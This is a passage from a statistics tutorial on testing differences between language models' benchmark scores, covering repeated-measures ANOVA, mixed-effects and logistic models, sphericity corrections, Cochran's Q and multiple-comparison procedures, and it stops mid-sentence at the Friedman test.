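Mandujano Reyes applied both kinds of ANOVA to six open models with about 7 billion parameters each, using their published answers to 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions. Mandujano Reyes chose these models because their scores were close, ranging from 23.8% to 29.1%. The overall test gave F(5, 7480) = 4.45 and p = 0.00048 when the ANOVA included a separate effect for each question. A one-way ANOVA on the same answers gave F(5, 8976) = 2.90 and p = 0.013.

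The model mean square is the same in both analyses, so the two F values differ only because of the noise. Question effects removed about 35% of it (1 − 2.90/4.45). In the four-dataset example, dataset effects removed over 99%, because a dataset's average difficulty affects all three models almost equally, whereas two weak models often disagree about a single multiple-choice question.

A significant F shows only that the six models are not all equally accurate. Finding out which ones differ takes further tests, and these distinguish only some of the 15 pairs.

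### Mixed-effects models

The hand calculation needs a complete table. When some answers are missing, or the questions come in groups of unequal size, researchers usually fit a mixed-effects model, named for its mix of fixed and random factors. The machine-learning models being compared are a fixed factor, and the software estimates an average for each. The questions are a random factor, and the software estimates only the variance of difficulty across the population they came from.

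MMLU-Pro questions belong to 14 subjects, so Mandujano Reyes's full version has two random terms:

score = overall mean + model effect + subject effect + question effect + residual

The first attempt included the subject but forgot the question. The table compares the two fits.

| Random effects | Variance between subjects | Variance between questions | Residual variance | Standard error of a gap | Overall test |
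|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject only | 0.0110 | – | 0.1834 | 0.0157 | F = 3.07, p = 0.009 |
| Subject and question | 0.0106 | 0.0572 | 0.1265 | 0.0130 | F = 4.45, p = 0.00048 |

The standard error of the gap between two models is √(2 × residual variance/1,497), which gives the values in the fifth column. Without a question term, differences in difficulty within each subject become part of the residual. Adding their variance, 0.0572, to the 0.1265 left when the question term is included gives almost exactly the larger residual variance of 0.1834. The subject term does little to reduce this, because subjects account for little of the variation. The resulting standard error of 1.57 points is close to that of an unpaired test, about 1.6. Matching the 1.30 points achieved with the question term would take about 45% more questions.

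With both terms included and no missing answers, the mixed model gives exactly the same F as the repeated-measures ANOVA. But it can fail in its own ways. In an early version of a simulation with weakly grouped right-or-wrong answers, Mandujano Reyes found that the software estimated both variances as zero, which silently reduced the analysis to an ordinary one without groups.

The full model also assumes that a hard subject is equally hard for every model. If one model is unusually good at law, its lead depends on how many law questions there are, and a shared subject effect doesn't capture that. This can matter a great deal, as in Kotawala's comparison of two leading models on MMLU-Pro, where the gap was concentrated in a few subjects. To generalize to new subjects, a researcher needs another random term for the combination of model and subject.

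### Which assumptions matter most

ANOVA assumes that the items are independent, that the residuals are normally distributed, and that the differences between models are about equally variable for every pair. Independence matters most. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, describes an experiment in which researchers test ten rats on three days and treat the 30 measurements as 30 rats. They report a t-test with 28 degrees of freedom and p = 0.045. With ten rats in two groups, the test should have only 8 degrees of freedom, and the same t then gives p = 0.069. Lazic also cites a calculation showing that, for two groups of ten observations each, a correlation of 0.30 between observations in the same group raises the false-positive rate from 5% to 37%.

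Repeated runs of a benchmark cause the same problem, as *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) also warns. A researcher should therefore average each item's runs before the ANOVA, as before a paired t-test.

Normality matters much less, because F depends on averages, which are close to normal when there are many items, even if single scores are not. *Repeated measures ANOVA and adjusted F-tests when sphericity is violated* (Blanca, Arnau and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier simulations in which strongly skewed scores did not distort the false-positive rate of repeated-measures ANOVA, even with samples as small as ten, provided the third assumption held.

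The third assumption, called sphericity, is that the difference between two models' scores has the same variance for every pair of models. In the four-dataset example, the variance is 0.67 for B minus A, 2.00 for C minus A and 4.67 for C minus B. ANOVA pools all three into one residual mean square, which is half their average. With only two models there is only one difference, so sphericity can't be violated.

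When sphericity fails, large F values occur too often. The usual remedy multiplies both degrees of freedom by a factor ε, which is 1 under perfect sphericity and can fall as low as 1/(K − 1) for K models. Two common estimates of ε, Greenhouse–Geisser and the somewhat larger Huynh–Feldt, are calculated from the scores. Blanca and colleagues simulated three, four and six repeated measures on 10 to 300 subjects. Without a correction, the false-positive rate exceeded 7.5% whenever ε was below 0.70, however large the sample. Both corrections kept it between 2.5% and 7.5% throughout. If the two corrections lead to different conclusions, Blanca and colleagues advise using Greenhouse–Geisser for ε below 0.60 and Huynh–Feldt otherwise. They also doubt the value of Mauchly's test, which many researchers run first to check for sphericity, because it misses small violations and is unreliable when scores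 aren't normally distributed.

In the worked example, the Greenhouse–Geisser correction raises the p-value from 0.022 to 0.067, so the result is no longer significant at the 0.05 level. The estimated ε is 0.52, close to the minimum of 0.5 for three models, which reduces the degrees of freedom from 2 and 6 to about 1.04 and 3.12. Four datasets are too few to estimate ε well, so the corrected p-value is unreliable, but the original one no longer looks like strong evidence.

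In *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, Demšar (2006) rejects ANOVA for this kind of comparison and recommends the rank-based Friedman test instead. Demšar considers non-normal scores a minor problem but sees no reason to expect sphericity when different learning algorithms are applied to very different datasets.

The objection is weaker when the data are thousands of questions from one benchmark. In Mandujano Reyes's data, the standard error of the paired difference ranges only from 1.13 points, for two versions of the same model, to 1.40 points. Even with the largest possible correction (ε = 1/5), the overall test would remain significant (p = 0.035).

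### Right-or-wrong scores

Scores of 0 and 1 also fit the linear model poorly. Their variance, p(1 − p), depends on p, the accuracy being estimated, and adding up effects can predict an accuracy above 100%. Mandujano Reyes recommends treating F as an approximation for such scores and confirming it with another method.

Cochran's Q is an overall test made for right-or-wrong answers. It extends McNemar's test to more than two models, just as F extends the paired t-test. Write G for the number of items each model gets right and L for the number of models that get each item right. For K models,

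Q = (K − 1) × [K × ΣG² − (ΣG)²] / [K × ΣL − ΣL²]

The numerator grows as the models' totals move apart. Only items on which the models disagree add to the denominator, which measures noise. For the two prompts that got 400 and 420 of 500 questions right, with 50 discordant items, the formula gives 400/50 = 8, which equals McNemar's statistic. Under the null hypothesis, Q approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom.

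Q and F use the same sums of squares. With n questions, Q = n(K − 1)F/(F + n − 1), so the F of 4.45 in the MMLU-Pro data corresponds to a Q of 22.2. The p-value is 0.00048, the same as before, so treating right-or-wrong answers as ordinary numbers did not distort the result with this many questions.

*CodeAssay* (2026), a benchmark of 185 programming tasks, tests for an overall difference between seven models with Cochran's Q, then compares pairs of models with exact McNemar tests.

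A logistic mixed model goes further and estimates how much the models differ. It adds up effects on the scale of log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) gives a compact version:

log-odds of a right answer = model's level + item's easiness

The items' easiness values follow a normal distribution, and the analysis estimates its spread. Adding 0.5 to a model's level raises its chance of getting an item right from 50% to 62%, or from 95% to 97%. The increase shrinks near 100%, so no prediction can exceed it. The paper uses this statistical model to describe how item difficulty compares with the differences between machine-learning models, and tests those differences with Cochran's Q and McNemar's test.

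The random term should represent whatever the items share, such as a question template. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-examines GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems made by changing details in question templates. Variants of the same template resemble each other, so the analysis gives each template its own baseline difficulty. It then tests whether a model does worse on the variants than on the original questions.

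### Does a prompt change help some models and hurt others?

A team testing an old and a new prompt on several models has two fixed factors, prompt and model. The effect of one may depend on the other, which statisticians call an interaction. For example, Lai and Huang's Verify prompt harmed o4-mini but helped several other models. Its main effect, the average over all six models, was to lower false answers by about 2 points, which would mislead anyone using o4-mini.

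A repeated-measures ANOVA can test whether a new prompt affects some models more than others, which is called an interaction. The test uses each model's change on each item, the score with the new prompt minus the score with the old one, instead of the scores themselves. If the new prompt affects all models equally, their average changes differ only by noise and F is near 1. With two models, this is a paired t-test on the difference between their changes.

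Testing the prompt on each model separately does not show whether its effect differs between models. Suppose one model gains 4 points and another gains 2, each with a standard error of 1.8. The first gain has p = 0.03 and the second has p = 0.27, so the prompt may appear to work on only one model. But if the errors in the two gains are unrelated, the 2-point difference between them has a standard error of 2.5 points and p = 0.43.

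The mistake is common. *Claims of sex-dependent effects in the behavioral and brain sciences* examined 200 articles whose titles claimed that an effect depended on sex. In 111 of them, the researchers had tested females and males separately and treated differing p-values as evidence of a sex difference.

*Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports a study in which language models predicted people's survey answers. For one survey item, a prompt change raised agreement with the real answers by 0.014 for Claude and 0.080 for GPT, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. To compare the two changes directly, the study resampled the respondents, recalculated both changes on each resample and subtracted GPT's from Claude's. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.172 to 0.045. It includes zero,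 so the data don't show that the two models respond differently.

Interactions can also change which model looks best. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) measured how much 29 models improved on two mathematics tests when prompted to reason step by step, compared with a baseline prompt. Switching to a different baseline prompt reversed the order of about 20% of the model pairs. Rewording the baseline's request for only the answer was enough to reverse 13.2% of pairs on one test and 9.3% on the other.

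Some interactions depend on the scale of measurement. If a prompt raises one model from 50% to 60% and another from 90% to 93.1%, the gains are very different in percentage points but equal in log-odds. An ANOVA on accuracy could find an interaction where a logistic regression finds none. Changing the scale can't remove an interaction in which one model improves and the other gets worse.

Testing for an interaction also requires more than one score for each combination of model and dataset. In the four-dataset example, C leads A by 5 points on the third dataset and by 2 or 3 on the others. C may be better suited to that dataset, or the larger lead may be due to chance, and one score per combination isn't enough to tell which. *STAT 516 Lec 09 annotated*, a university statistics lecture, explains that without repeated measurements, the residual sum of squares is really the interaction sum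 of squares, and ANOVA uses it as the noise.

### Checking a published ANOVA

A reader can check much of an ANOVA from the few numbers in the text. For K models on n shared items, the degrees of freedom should be K − 1 and (K − 1)(n − 1). Mandujano Reyes compares six models on 1,497 questions, and 5 × 1,496 gives the reported 7,480. The reader can then recalculate the p-value from F and its degrees of freedom with any statistics package or spreadsheet. Sometimes the reader can also recalculate F itself. The squared distances of the six published accuracies from their average add up to 0.00185. Multiplying by 1,497 and dividing by 5 and by the residual variance of 0.1265 gives about 4.4, which matches the reported 4.45 up to rounding.

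Yousefi, Shahi and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Prompt Perturbation on Reducing Bias and Hallucination*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 on three reasoning tasks. They took 40 questions from each task and had GPT-4 reword them, which produced 120 reworded questions per task. They then used a two-way ANOVA to compare the models' F1 scores. For every task they report 3 and 36 degrees of freedom, but the p-values don't fit:

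| Task | Reported F(3, 36) | Reported p | p with 36 degrees of freedom | p with 9 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical deduction | 7.0 | 0.009 | 0.0008 | 0.00997 |
| Sports understanding | 35.9 | 2.45 × 10⁻⁵ | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2.46 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Coloured objects | 163.6 | 3.63 × 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻²¹ | 3.62 × 10⁻⁸ |

With 9 in place of 36, the second and third p-values match the reported values almost exactly, and so does the first if the paper truncated it instead of rounding. A sphericity correction can't explain the mismatch, because it would also have reduced the 3 and, with four models, can't reduce 36 below 12.

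The 9 most likely comes from the number of prompt versions. An F1 score describes a whole set of answers, so a single question doesn't have one. The original questions and three rewordings make four versions, which would give each model four F1 scores. The calculation would then be (4 − 1) × (4 − 1) = 9. The 36 may be 40 questions minus four models. That would be correct if 40 separate scores were divided among the four models, but here every model answered all 40 questions. A repeated-measures ANOVA on the individual answers would have 3 × 39 = 117 instead.

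The models still differ significantly with 9 degrees of freedom. However, if the ANOVA used one score per model and version, its noise is the variation between wordings of the same 40 questions. The p-values then show that the differences are unlikely to come from the choice of wording, but they don't show whether the differences would hold on another 40 questions.

Yousefi and colleagues' main conclusion is that rewording helps some models more than others, which is a claim about an interaction. On logical deduction, Claude 3's F1 score rose from 40.0 to 82.3 and GPT-4's from 30.0 to 43.4, while GPT-3.5's fell from 37.5 to 30.2 and GPT-4o's from 32.5 to 26.0. To support the conclusion, they ran a separate t-test for each model and found a significant change only for Claude, but they reported no test of the interaction. Claude's gain is so large that such a test might well confirm the conclusion.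 The test would require the individual answers, so that the four models' changes could be compared question by question.

*statcheck* (Nuijten and Polanin, 2020) describes a program that does this recalculation in bulk, reading test results from articles and recomputing their p-values. According to the summary in *Research practices and statistical reporting quality in 250 economic psychology master's theses*, the program found at least one inconsistent p-value in 49.6% of articles from six leading psychology journals, and one that changed the statistical conclusion in 12.9%. *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* compared the program with manual checking and found that it picked up 67.5% of the results, missing many that were in tables. The program also doesn't check whether the degrees of freedom suit the experiment. It would not flag Lazic's analysis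 of ten rats, because a t of 2.1 with 28 degrees of freedom does give p = 0.045.

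## Which models differ once the overall test finds a difference?

After a significant F, researchers use follow-up tests, also called post-hoc tests, to compare the models in pairs and find out which ones differ. K models make K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so three models make 3 pairs and nine make 36. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives the example of a team that tries eight models with five prompts each. Comparing every pair of the 40 combinations takes 780 tests.

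A family of comparisons is a set of tests over which a researcher wants to limit false positives together. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in the family.

### How false positives accumulate

Six independent tests have a 26.5% chance of producing at least one false positive (1 − 0.95⁶), since each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding no difference. In the simulation by Mandujano Reyes, where the tests overlapped, the rate was 19.2%, and dividing the significance threshold by six lowered it to 4.2%.

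Overlap lowers the rate because it makes false positives cluster in the same runs. If one model gets lucky with the questions, it looks too good in all three of its pairs. The average number of false positives is 6 × 0.05 = 0.3 per run whether or not the tests overlap. Independent tests would spread them over 26.5% of runs, with about 1.1 in each affected run, while overlapping tests produce them in only 19.2% of runs, with about 1.6 in each.

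The gap between the two calculations widens with more models. For 12 models with equal averages, which form 66 pairs, OnlineStatBook's *All Pairwise Comparisons Among Means* gives a probability of about 0.70 for at least one false positive, while the formula for independent tests gives 0.97. By either calculation, a team that tests every pair without a correction will probably report a false difference.

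### Bonferroni and Holm

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, m. With six tests and a threshold of 0.05, each p-value must be below 0.05/6 = 0.0083. The correction doesn't require the tests to be independent, although Demšar repeats a remark that it does. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, even if the events are related, and six probabilities of 0.0083 add up to 0.05. Overlap between the tests only makes the correction stricter than necessary.

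A stricter threshold also makes real differences harder to detect. Kotawala calculates that, for a family of 40 comparisons, the Bonferroni correction requires 2.11 times as many items to reach 80% power.

Holm's procedure recovers some of that power. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. Once a p-value exceeds its threshold, that comparison and all the remaining ones count as non-significant.

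The three models on four datasets from the ANOVA example show the difference. A separate paired t-test for each pair gives these results:

| Pair | Gap (points) | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 2 | 0.0163 | 0.0167 | 0.0167 |
| C over A | 3 | 0.0240 | 0.0167 | 0.0250 |
| C over B | 1 | 0.42 | 0.0167 | 0.0500 |

Under Bonferroni, only B's lead over A is significant. Under Holm, C's lead over A is significant too.

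The error rate stays at or below 5% even though the threshold relaxes. Suppose that k of the m null hypotheses are true. When Holm's procedure reaches the first of these, it has rejected at most the m − k false ones, so the threshold is at most 0.05/k. A false positive can therefore occur only if at least one of the k true hypotheses has a p-value below 0.05/k, and by the same addition as before, the probability of that is at most 5%. Like Bonferroni, the procedure only assumes that each p-value is valid on its own.

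Software usually reports adjusted p-values, which the reader can compare directly with 0.05. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) describes the calculation for a family of 27 tests. The calculation multiplies the smallest p-value by 27, the next by 26 and so on. It then raises any result that is lower than the one before it to match that result, and caps everything at 1. In the three-model example, 3 × 0.0163 = 0.049 and 2 × 0.0240 = 0.048, so both adjusted p-values are 0.049.

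Holm never finds fewer differences than Bonferroni, and any extra ones it finds can affect a decision. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) tests whether candidate settings for an automated evaluator keep the error rate below 2.5%. One candidate passes under Holm, but only after the other six have passed, and it fails under Bonferroni. The choice of correction therefore determines which setting the evaluator uses.

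On average, though, Holm gains little over Bonferroni. Arawjo simulated 3 to 20 models scored on shared items and counted how often each procedure separated the best model from every other. For graded scores, Bonferroni did so 39.3% of the time and Holm 40.5%. Two less familiar procedures, Shaffer and Romano–Wolf, reached about 41.5%. Shaffer's procedure uses the fact that if models A and B differ, C can't be equal to both, so after one rejection among three models, at most one of the other two null hypotheses can be true. Romano–Wolf accounts for the correlation between tests by resampling whole items, keeping all the models' scores on an item together. Arawjo recommends Romano–Wolf for 30 or more items, and Shaffer for fewer items or when right or wrong answers are very rare.

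### Tukey and Dunnett

Tukey's test sets a single threshold for the gaps between all pairs. It asks how large the gap between the highest and lowest averages would be if all the models were equally good. If that gap exceeds the threshold only 5% of the time, then the chance that any pair exceeds it is also 5%. The threshold is

q × √(residual mean square/n)

The square root is the standard error of one model's average over n items or datasets. The multiplier q comes from a table and depends on the number of models and the residual degrees of freedom. For three models and 6 degrees of freedom, Penn State's *Tukey Test for Pairwise Mean Comparisons* lists 4.34. The residual mean square in the example was 1.22, so the threshold is 4.34 × √(1.22/4) = 2.4 points. C beats A by 3 points, which is significant. B is 2 points above A and 1 point below C, so it doesn't differ significantly from either.

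Holm's procedure, unlike Tukey's test, found a difference between B and A because the two tests estimate noise differently. The paired t-test uses only the differences between B and A, which hardly vary (2, 3, 1 and 2 points). Tukey's test pools the noise from all three pairs, including the differences between B and C, which vary much more. Pooling gives a better estimate if the differences are equally variable for every pair (sphericity). Otherwise, the pooled estimate is too high for some pairs and too low for others, and Demšar warns that this distorts follow-up tests even more than the overall test. Four datasets are too few to tell which analysis is right, so a team should choose its procedure before seeing the results.

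Dunnett's test compares several models with one baseline, such as the model already in use, so it needs only K − 1 comparisons. As the University of Virginia Library's *Understanding Dunnett's Test* explains, the test statistic is the usual t, and only the critical value changes. This value comes from the joint distribution of all the comparisons with the baseline and rises with the number of models.

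If A is the baseline, Berry College's *Critical Values of the Dunnett Test* (2015) gives 2.86 for three models and 6 degrees of freedom. The standard error of a gap is √(2 × 1.22/4) = 0.78, so a model must differ from A by 2.24 points. The table compares the procedures on the same pooled noise:

| Procedure | Comparisons covered | Smallest significant gap |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | One pair | 1.91 points |
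| Dunnett | B with A, C with A | 2.24 points |
| Tukey | All three pairs | 2.40 points |
| Bonferroni | All three pairs | 2.57 points |

Dunnett's advantage over Tukey grows with the number of models, but it depends on naming the baseline in advance. A team that looks at the scores and then compares the winner with every other model has picked the most extreme pairs, so it needs a correction that covers all pairs of models, as Tukey's does.

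Tukey's error rate is exact only when every model has the same number of scores and the errors are independent and equally variable. The Tukey–Kramer variant handles unequal numbers of scores. For mixed-effects models and unbalanced data, Mandujano Reyes treats Tukey's adjustment as an approximation and recommends Holm or Bonferroni to researchers who need a guarantee.

### Not separated does not mean equal

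Adding and subtracting the Tukey threshold from each difference in means gives 95% confidence intervals that hold for all three pairs together. The interval for B's lead over A is −0.4 to 4.4 points, and the interval for C's lead over B is −1.4 to 3.4. The data are therefore compatible with B being equal to A or more than 4 points better.

When tests find that C is better than A but don't distinguish B from either, Demšar says that the data are insufficient to place B, and calls it "a statistical nonsense" to conclude that a method belongs to two groups. Putting B in a top group with C and a bottom group with A would imply that B equals both, which is impossible if C is better than A.

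Published tables often mark averages with letters, and two averages that share a letter are not significantly different. In Penn State's example, a greenhouse experiment with four treatments, the averages are 29.20, 28.60, 25.87 and 21.00. Tukey's threshold is 2.82, so the letters are a, ab, b and c. The second treatment shares a letter with both the first and the third, although those two differ significantly from each other. A shared letter means only that the test didn't detect a difference, and more data could reveal one.

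Pairwise comparisons sometimes find no significant difference between any two models. *CADEngBench* (2026), a benchmark for computer-aided design, compares eight models on each of its measures, using exact McNemar tests with Holm's correction for the 28 pairs. On the part that tests structural behaviour, no two models differ significantly after correction. The paper attributes this to insufficient evidence, since that part has fewer comparable cases, and does not conclude that the models perform equally well.

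### Fifteen pairs on MMLU-Pro

Mandujano Reyes's six open models make 15 pairs. On the 1,497 shared questions, five pairs have p-values below 0.05 before correction, and three of these survive both Bonferroni and Holm. The table also shows the results from the mixed-effects model with subject and question terms:

| Pair, higher score first | Gap (points) | Paired p | Holm threshold | Mixed-model p | Tukey-adjusted p |
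|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 5.3 | <0.001 | 0.0033 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 4.0 | 0.001 | 0.0036 | 0.002 | 0.025 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1, Yi-6B | 3.8 | 0.003 | 0.0038 | 0.0034 | 0.040 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1, Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 3.7 | 0.009 | 0.0042 | 0.005 | 0.053 |
| Yi-6B-Chat, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 3.3 | 0.010 | 0.0045 | 0.010 | 0.105 |

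The third pair is borderline. Its p-value is below Bonferroni's threshold for 15 tests, 0.0033, in the paired test but just above it, at 0.0034, in the mixed model. The gap is the same in both analyses, but the standard error is 1.27 points in the paired test, which uses only these two models, and 1.30 in the mixed model, which pools the noise from all six. Both analyses are sound. The mixed model's result would pass under Holm, whose threshold for the third-smallest p-value is 0.0038, and under Tukey. Reporting only "significant" or "not significant" would hide how close these results are.

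The pairs that remain significantly different don't produce a ranking of the six models. Mistral-7B-v0.1 is significantly better than Yi-6B but not Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, although Yi-6B and Qwen1.5-7B-Chat are only 0.1 points apart. Yi-6B-Chat, in third place, does not differ significantly from any other model.

Mandujano Reyes also describes a mistake in an earlier version of the analysis, which applied Bonferroni's threshold to p-values that already included Tukey's adjustment. Correcting twice can hide real differences, so it helps to check whether the software has already adjusted the p-values.

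### Does the overall test have to come first?

Penn State and Mandujano Reyes both advise running follow-up tests only after a significant overall test. Some researchers also think a significant F-test justifies comparing the pairs without any correction, a procedure known as Fisher's protected least significant difference.

Making uncorrected pairwise comparisons only after a significant overall test works if all the models are equally good. The overall test is then significant only 5% of the time, and otherwise the researcher doesn't compare pairs. But suppose one of ten models is much worse than the other nine, which are all equal. The overall test will almost certainly be significant, correctly, and the researcher will then make 36 uncorrected comparisons among the nine equal models. Teaching notes from the University of New Hampshire put the chance of a false positive at up to 84%, using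 the formula for independent tests. The true figure is lower because some pairs share a model, but it is still far above 5%.

The course notes *Multiple Comparisons* point out that three models are an exception. If one differs from the other two, only one pair can be equal, so only one false positive is possible, with a probability of 5%. In the worked example, F was significant (p = 0.022), so the researcher could use the uncorrected threshold of 1.91 points and conclude that B beats A as well. That conclusion also depends on the sphericity assumption, because the Greenhouse–Geisser correction raised the overall p-value to 0.067.

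Tukey's and Holm's procedures don't require a significant overall test first. If their assumptions hold, they limit the family-wise error rate to 5% no matter which models differ. Lecture notes from Utah State University call this the strong family-wise error rate, and list Fisher's procedure as controlling only the weaker kind, which assumes that all the null hypotheses are true. The notes favor methods that also give simultaneous confidence intervals, such as Tukey's and Bonferroni's.

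Requiring a significant F before using Tukey's test can hide a difference that Tukey's test would detect. For example, if ten models are compared on a large test set, eight might score exactly the average, one 2.3 standard errors above it and one 2.3 below. The gap between the highest and lowest is 4.6 standard errors, just over Tukey's threshold of about 4.5. But the eight average models lower the overall F to 1.18, which gives a p of about 0.3.

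The overall test can also find a difference when Tukey's test finds none. If five models are 1.5 standard errors above the average and five are 1.5 below, F is 2.5 and p is below 0.01, but the largest gap between two models is 3 standard errors, which is too small for Tukey's test to detect. The only valid conclusion is then that some of the models differ. Demšar saw the same disagreement between rank-based tests in a few of every thousand experiments.

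The overall test is useful for finding out whether the choice of model matters at all. A team that wants to know which models differ can skip it and use Tukey's test or pairwise tests with Holm's correction.

### Nine models on MMLU

Chandrahas used Holm's correction in the comparison of nine models on MMLU. A ranking implies a claim about every pair, so the family was all 36 comparisons, including those between distant models. A normal approximation from the published accuracies shows how close the three non-significant gaps between neighbours came:

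| Neighbours, higher score first | Gap (points) | Approximate p-value | Holm threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3 8B | 1.3 | 0.0174 | 0.0167 |
| Llama 3 70B, Nemotron-4 340B | 1.0 | 0.0253 | 0.0250 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o | 0.8 | 0.0287 | 0.0500 |

All three pairs of models would differ significantly if tested alone. Under Holm, the first p-value narrowly misses its threshold, so the procedure stops without testing the other two, even though the third is well below its own threshold. Chandrahas calculated p-values by randomly reshuffling answers between models, which gave all three pairs the same adjusted value of 0.065. They tie because adjusted p-values can't decrease along the sorted list.

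The size of the family doesn't affect these three pairs. The other 33 pairs have smaller p-values and pass first, so the last three thresholds would be the same if the family contained only the eight neighbouring pairs. Under Bonferroni, by contrast, the threshold would be 0.0014 for 36 tests and 0.00625 for eight.

Chandrahas worked from overall accuracies alone, reconstructing each model's answers as a list of ones and zeros that matched its accuracy, and used an unpaired test. If the models' answers are positively correlated, a paired test would lower every p-value. The 33 significant pairs would then remain significant, and at most three neighbouring pairs would not differ significantly.

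The true count is probably lower than three. A correlation of about 0.1 between models' answers would be enough to make all three pairs significant. Kotawala found correlations of 0.45 to 0.99 between neighbouring models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro.

The upper bound assumes that the questions are independent, and grouping them by subject can raise the count. When Kotawala treated MMLU-Pro's subjects as groups, the number of neighbouring pairs with too few questions to detect the observed gap with 80% power rose from four of nine to six. The bound also assumes that the published accuracies are comparable. Chandrahas notes that the source table doesn't say whether all nine models were tested with the same software or whether companies reported some of the scores themselves. Correcting for multiple comparisons can't remove the effect of testing models differently.

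## How are models ranked over many datasets?

To claim that a model or learning algorithm is better in general, a researcher needs results from many datasets, each counted as one observation. But a one-point gain on one dataset may not be comparable to a one-point gain on another.

Demšar illustrates the usual tests with C4.5, a program that builds decision trees. Its setting m is the smallest number of training examples allowed in a leaf, and its setting cf controls how heavily the program prunes the tree. The four variants tune neither setting, only m, only cf, or both. The scores are areas under the ROC curve (AUC), on which guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1. The brackets after each score give the variant's rank on that dataset, where 1 is best and tied variants share an average rank. The last column shows the gain from tuning m alone, and its brackets rank the gains by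 size, ignoring their signs.

| Dataset | C4.5 | C4.5+cf | C4.5+m | C4.5+m+cf | Gain from m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (sample) | 0.763 (4) | 0.771 (2) | 0.768 (3) | 0.798 (1) | +0.005 (3.5) |
| Breast cancer | 0.599 (1) | 0.590 (3) | 0.591 (2) | 0.569 (4) | −0.008 (7) |
| Breast cancer Wisconsin | 0.954 (4) | 0.968 (2) | 0.971 (1) | 0.967 (3) | +0.017 (9) |
| Cmc | 0.628 (4) | 0.654 (3) | 0.661 (1) | 0.657 (2) | +0.033 (12) |
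| Ionosphere | 0.882 (4) | 0.886 (3) | 0.888 (2) | 0.898 (1) | +0.006 (5) |
| Iris | 0.936 (1) | 0.916 (4) | 0.931 (2.5) | 0.931 (2.5) | −0.005 (3.5) |
| Liver disorders | 0.661 (3) | 0.609 (4) | 0.668 (2) | 0.685 (1) | +0.007 (6) |
| Lung cancer | 0.583 (2.5) | 0.563 (4) | 0.583 (2.5) | 0.625 (1) | 0 (1.5) |
| Lymphography | 0.775 (4) | 0.866 (2) | 0.838 (3) | 0.875 (1) | +0.063 (14) |
| Mushroom | 1 (2.5) | 1 (2.5) | 1 (2.5) | 1 (2.5) | 0 (1.5) |
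| Primary tumor | 0.940 (4) | 0.965 (1) | 0.962 (2.5) | 0.962 (2.5) | +0.022 (11) |
| Rheum | 0.619 (3) | 0.614 (4) | 0.666 (2) | 0.669 (1) | +0.047 (13) |
| Voting | 0.972 (4) | 0.975 (2) | 0.981 (1) | 0.975 (3) | +0.009 (8) |
| Wine | 0.957 (3) | 0.946 (4) | 0.978 (1) | 0.970 (2) | +0.021 (10) |
| Average rank | 3.143 | 2.893 | 2.000 | 1.964 | |

Tuning m raised AUC seven times as much on lymphography as on voting. But it removed 28% of the remaining distance to a perfect score on lymphography and 32% on voting, so by that measure the voting gain is larger. Averaging the gains over datasets assumes that one of these scales is right. The average AUC gain is 0.0155, and half of it comes from two datasets, lymphography and rheum.

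Demšar considers such averages meaningless unless the datasets are closely related, such as records of the same disease from several hospitals. The paired t-test and repeated-measures ANOVA compare averages, so they have the same problem. This and sphericity are two reasons Demšar prefers tests based on ranks.

### Comparing two models

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the differences between two models by size and then adds up the ranks separately for each direction. In the example, the ranks of the gains add up to R⁺ = 93 and those of the losses to R⁻ = 12, with the two ties split evenly between them. If tuning m made no difference, both sums would be near 52.5, half of the total. For larger numbers of datasets, the smaller sum T gives an approximately normal statistic:

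z = (T − N(N + 1)/4) / √(N(N + 1)(2N + 1)/24)

With T = 12 and N = 14, z is −2.54 and p is about 0.011. Demšar instead uses a table of exact critical values, in which a T of 21 or less is significant at the 0.05 level.

The paired t-test gives a similar result here (p = 0.014), but it is sensitive to extreme values. If the gain on lymphography had been 0.2 instead of 0.063, the evidence for tuning would be stronger, yet the t-test's p-value would rise to 0.09 because the extra variability would outweigh the larger average. The Wilcoxon result wouldn't change, since 0.063 is already the largest gain.

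The sign test uses even less information because it only counts wins. C4.5+m wins on 11 of the 14 datasets, counting one of the two ties as a win. Demšar calls this significant, using a table whose critical values match a normal approximation. However, the exact probability of a split at least that uneven in 14 fair coin tosses is 0.057.

To filter out luck, some researchers count a win only if the difference is statistically significant on that dataset. Demšar objects that if one algorithm beat another on all of 1,000 independent datasets, luck would be a very poor explanation even if none of the differences were significant.

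Demšar compared the tests on 1,000 random sets of ten datasets, drawn from a collection of forty. The Wilcoxon test found significant differences more often than the t-test in almost all the comparisons of algorithms, and the sign test found far fewer. Nobody knows the true differences between algorithms on real datasets, so the experiment can't show which test was right more often. Demšar takes the Wilcoxon test's more frequent detections as a sign that real data violate the t-test's assumptions, since the t-test should be more powerful when they hold.

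### Comparing several models

The Friedman test is the rank-based counterpart of repeated-measures ANOVA. It asks whether the average ranks R of k models on N datasets are further apart than chance would make them:

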